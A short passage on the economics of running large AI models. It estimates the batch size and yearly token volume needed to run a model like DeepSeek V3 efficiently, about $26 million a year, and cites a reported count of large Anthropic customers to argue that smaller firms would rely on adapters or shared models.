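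If each company needed its own full set of weights, only very large companies could run them efficiently. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 should generate at least 2,400 responses at once to make good use of its chips. At 35 tokens a second each, that comes to about 2.6 trillion tokens a year, which would cost $26 million at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. About 250 organisations spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Smaller customers would have to rely on adapters, notes or the shared model.
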